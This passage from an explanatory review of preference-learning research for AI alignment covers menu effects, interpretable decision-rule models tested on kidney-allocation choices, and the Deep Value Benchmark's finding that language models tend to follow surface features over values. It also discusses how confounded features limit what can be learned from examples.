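Cake benefits from having appeared beside a weak alternative. If the diner had also found cookies acceptable 90% of the time beside fruit, cookies would average 75% and come first. The paper proves that this kind of learning produces a stable ranking under three conditions:

- The preference between two options is the same on every menu that includes both.
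- Preferences learned from different menus are transitive when put together.
- For any two options, each has appeared without the other equally often.

Laboratory experiments often meet the third condition by showing people every option equally often, which may make preferences look more stable than they are elsewhere. The model also measures the similarity of two menus by the options they share, so the diner's memories don't help with a new menu that has no options in common with earlier ones.

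### Learning the rules a person uses

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to recover the rules people use to make decisions. Their model first converts each fact about an option into points, using a rule learned from a person's choices, then adds up each option's points and compares the totals. Context enters the model because one fact can change the rule for another.

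They tested it on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the model fitted to one participant's choices, extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents, and going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. The model predicted 78% of this participant's choices correctly, compared with 76% for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact a fixed weight.

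Across all participants, the difference almost disappeared. The new model was right 90% of the time in both studies, and logistic regression was right 90% and 89% of the time. The new model's main benefit is that people can inspect its rules. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cousins and colleagues suggest that if the model finds a rule that comes from tiredness or misleading wording, the user could replace it with a better one. The user would first have to recognise the rule as a mistake.

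The model allows for context but cannot represent a cycle. Cousins and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, an assumption they describe as weaker than the usual forms of transitivity. They also assume that the order of the two options doesn't matter and that every probability can occur, and they prove that these three assumptions imply that each patient has a single score. They acknowledge that people sometimes violate transitivity, but describe their assumptions as an account of how a person would ideally decide.

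The context in this model consists of facts about the patient. These facts can help a learner handle an unfamiliar combination of age and dependents, but they don't cover changes in the person making the decision, such as those Keswani and colleagues found between sessions.

### Do models follow the value or the surface feature?

All these methods need to pick out the part of a person's behaviour that will carry over to a new situation. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models pick out values. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's value will recommend any doctor who takes time to explain treatments, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend only family doctors.

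The benchmark includes such coincidences by design. In the examples a model sees, a user always chooses the same pairing of a value and a surface feature over another pairing. For example, the user always chooses avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test question swaps the features, so the user chooses between avoiding harm in informal language and justice in formal language. The model predicts which option the user will take. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

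Ashkinaze and colleagues used 11 values, including fairness, loyalty to tradition and keeping promises, and 20 surface features. They set the choices in eight areas where companies sell AI assistants, such as healthcare and finance. Nine models each answered about 12,000 questions after seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples.

The models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature the other 70%. Every model scored below the 50% that random guessing would give, and the larger version of a model usually did no better than the smaller one. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The rate varied with the value, and was 51% when the user cared about tradition.

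People helped to check the materials in three ways:

- They rated whether each contrast was a deep value or a shallow preference. For the surface features that Ashkinaze and colleagues selected, and the values, about 90% of the ratings that took a side were on the expected one.
- They learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice between two options. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials.
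- They matched options to the combinations of value and feature that the options were meant to express, and were right in 98% of 210 trials.

These checks show that people can recognise the values in the text. But the participants were told which values to look for, while the models had to infer them from examples. None of the three checks measured how often people would follow the value in the models' own task, so 50% is a benchmark for guessing, not human performance. The models were also highly accurate on the second and third tasks when the values were stated. Their difficulty seems to be inferring which value explains a set of choices.

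The examples also give no reason to favour the value over the surface feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that a learner cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Suppose a learner initially thinks a user is equally likely to follow the value or the surface feature, and assumes that either kind of user makes the matching choice 90% of the time. After 40 examples in which the value and the feature agree, the two explanations are still equally likely. If the two then disagree and the user follows the value, that one choice raises the probability of the value explanation to 90%, and a second such choice raises it to 99%.

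This explains why extra examples did not raise the benchmark score, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with the most. It also means that the score measures what a model assumes when the evidence doesn't settle what a person cares about, rather than how well it reasons from the evidence. These models usually assumed that people care about the surface feature. That is a reasonable guess for some choices, since a person may want a formal assistant, but a poor one for the patient choosing a doctor.

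Real data rarely contain perfect coincidences, and Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case. They tested models only on examples in a prompt and did not train any to look for values. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure may not apply to newer ones.

Weaker coincidences are common in human feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who tend to ask specialised questions and prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their judgments may learn to score technical answers highly for any specialised question, even when a worried patient is asking. Adding more of the experts' questions to the data will not help. The model needs information about who is asking as an input, and its training data needs to include patients' judgments on specialised questions.

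### What has to stay the same in a new context

Each model can reach a new context only by assuming that something carries over from the old ones.

| Source | What has to carry over | How far the tests support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues | How a stated context affects which answer is better | Well supported for contexts written by GPT-4, but guessed contexts helped little with real votes |
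| Hong and colleagues | The single criterion behind a set of examples | Accuracy improves with more examples, if they share a criterion |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | A person's trade-offs between features | Built into the simulated people, and not tested with real ones |
| De Peuter and colleagues | What a person values, whatever the menu | Some support from separate rankings of districts |
| *Learning What to Want* | What was acceptable on similar menus | Reproduces the direction of known menu effects |
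| Cousins and colleagues | A person's rules for weighing facts | Supported for new pairs of patients in the same study |

The tests with real people mostly used new cases from a familiar task. A harder test would be to learn a person's preferences in some contexts and predict their choices in others, as Andrews and colleagues did when they trained models on one group's lotteries and tested them on another's. It would also have to include people whose trade-offs might change, such as those who are ill or have just had a child.

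Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data through targeted interventions, which vary one feature while holding others fixed. For example, suppose the diner has always been in a hurry on Wednesdays and never on other days. A learner could find out whether the hurry or the day explains the choice of cookies by offering dessert on a Wednesday when the diner isn't in a hurry.
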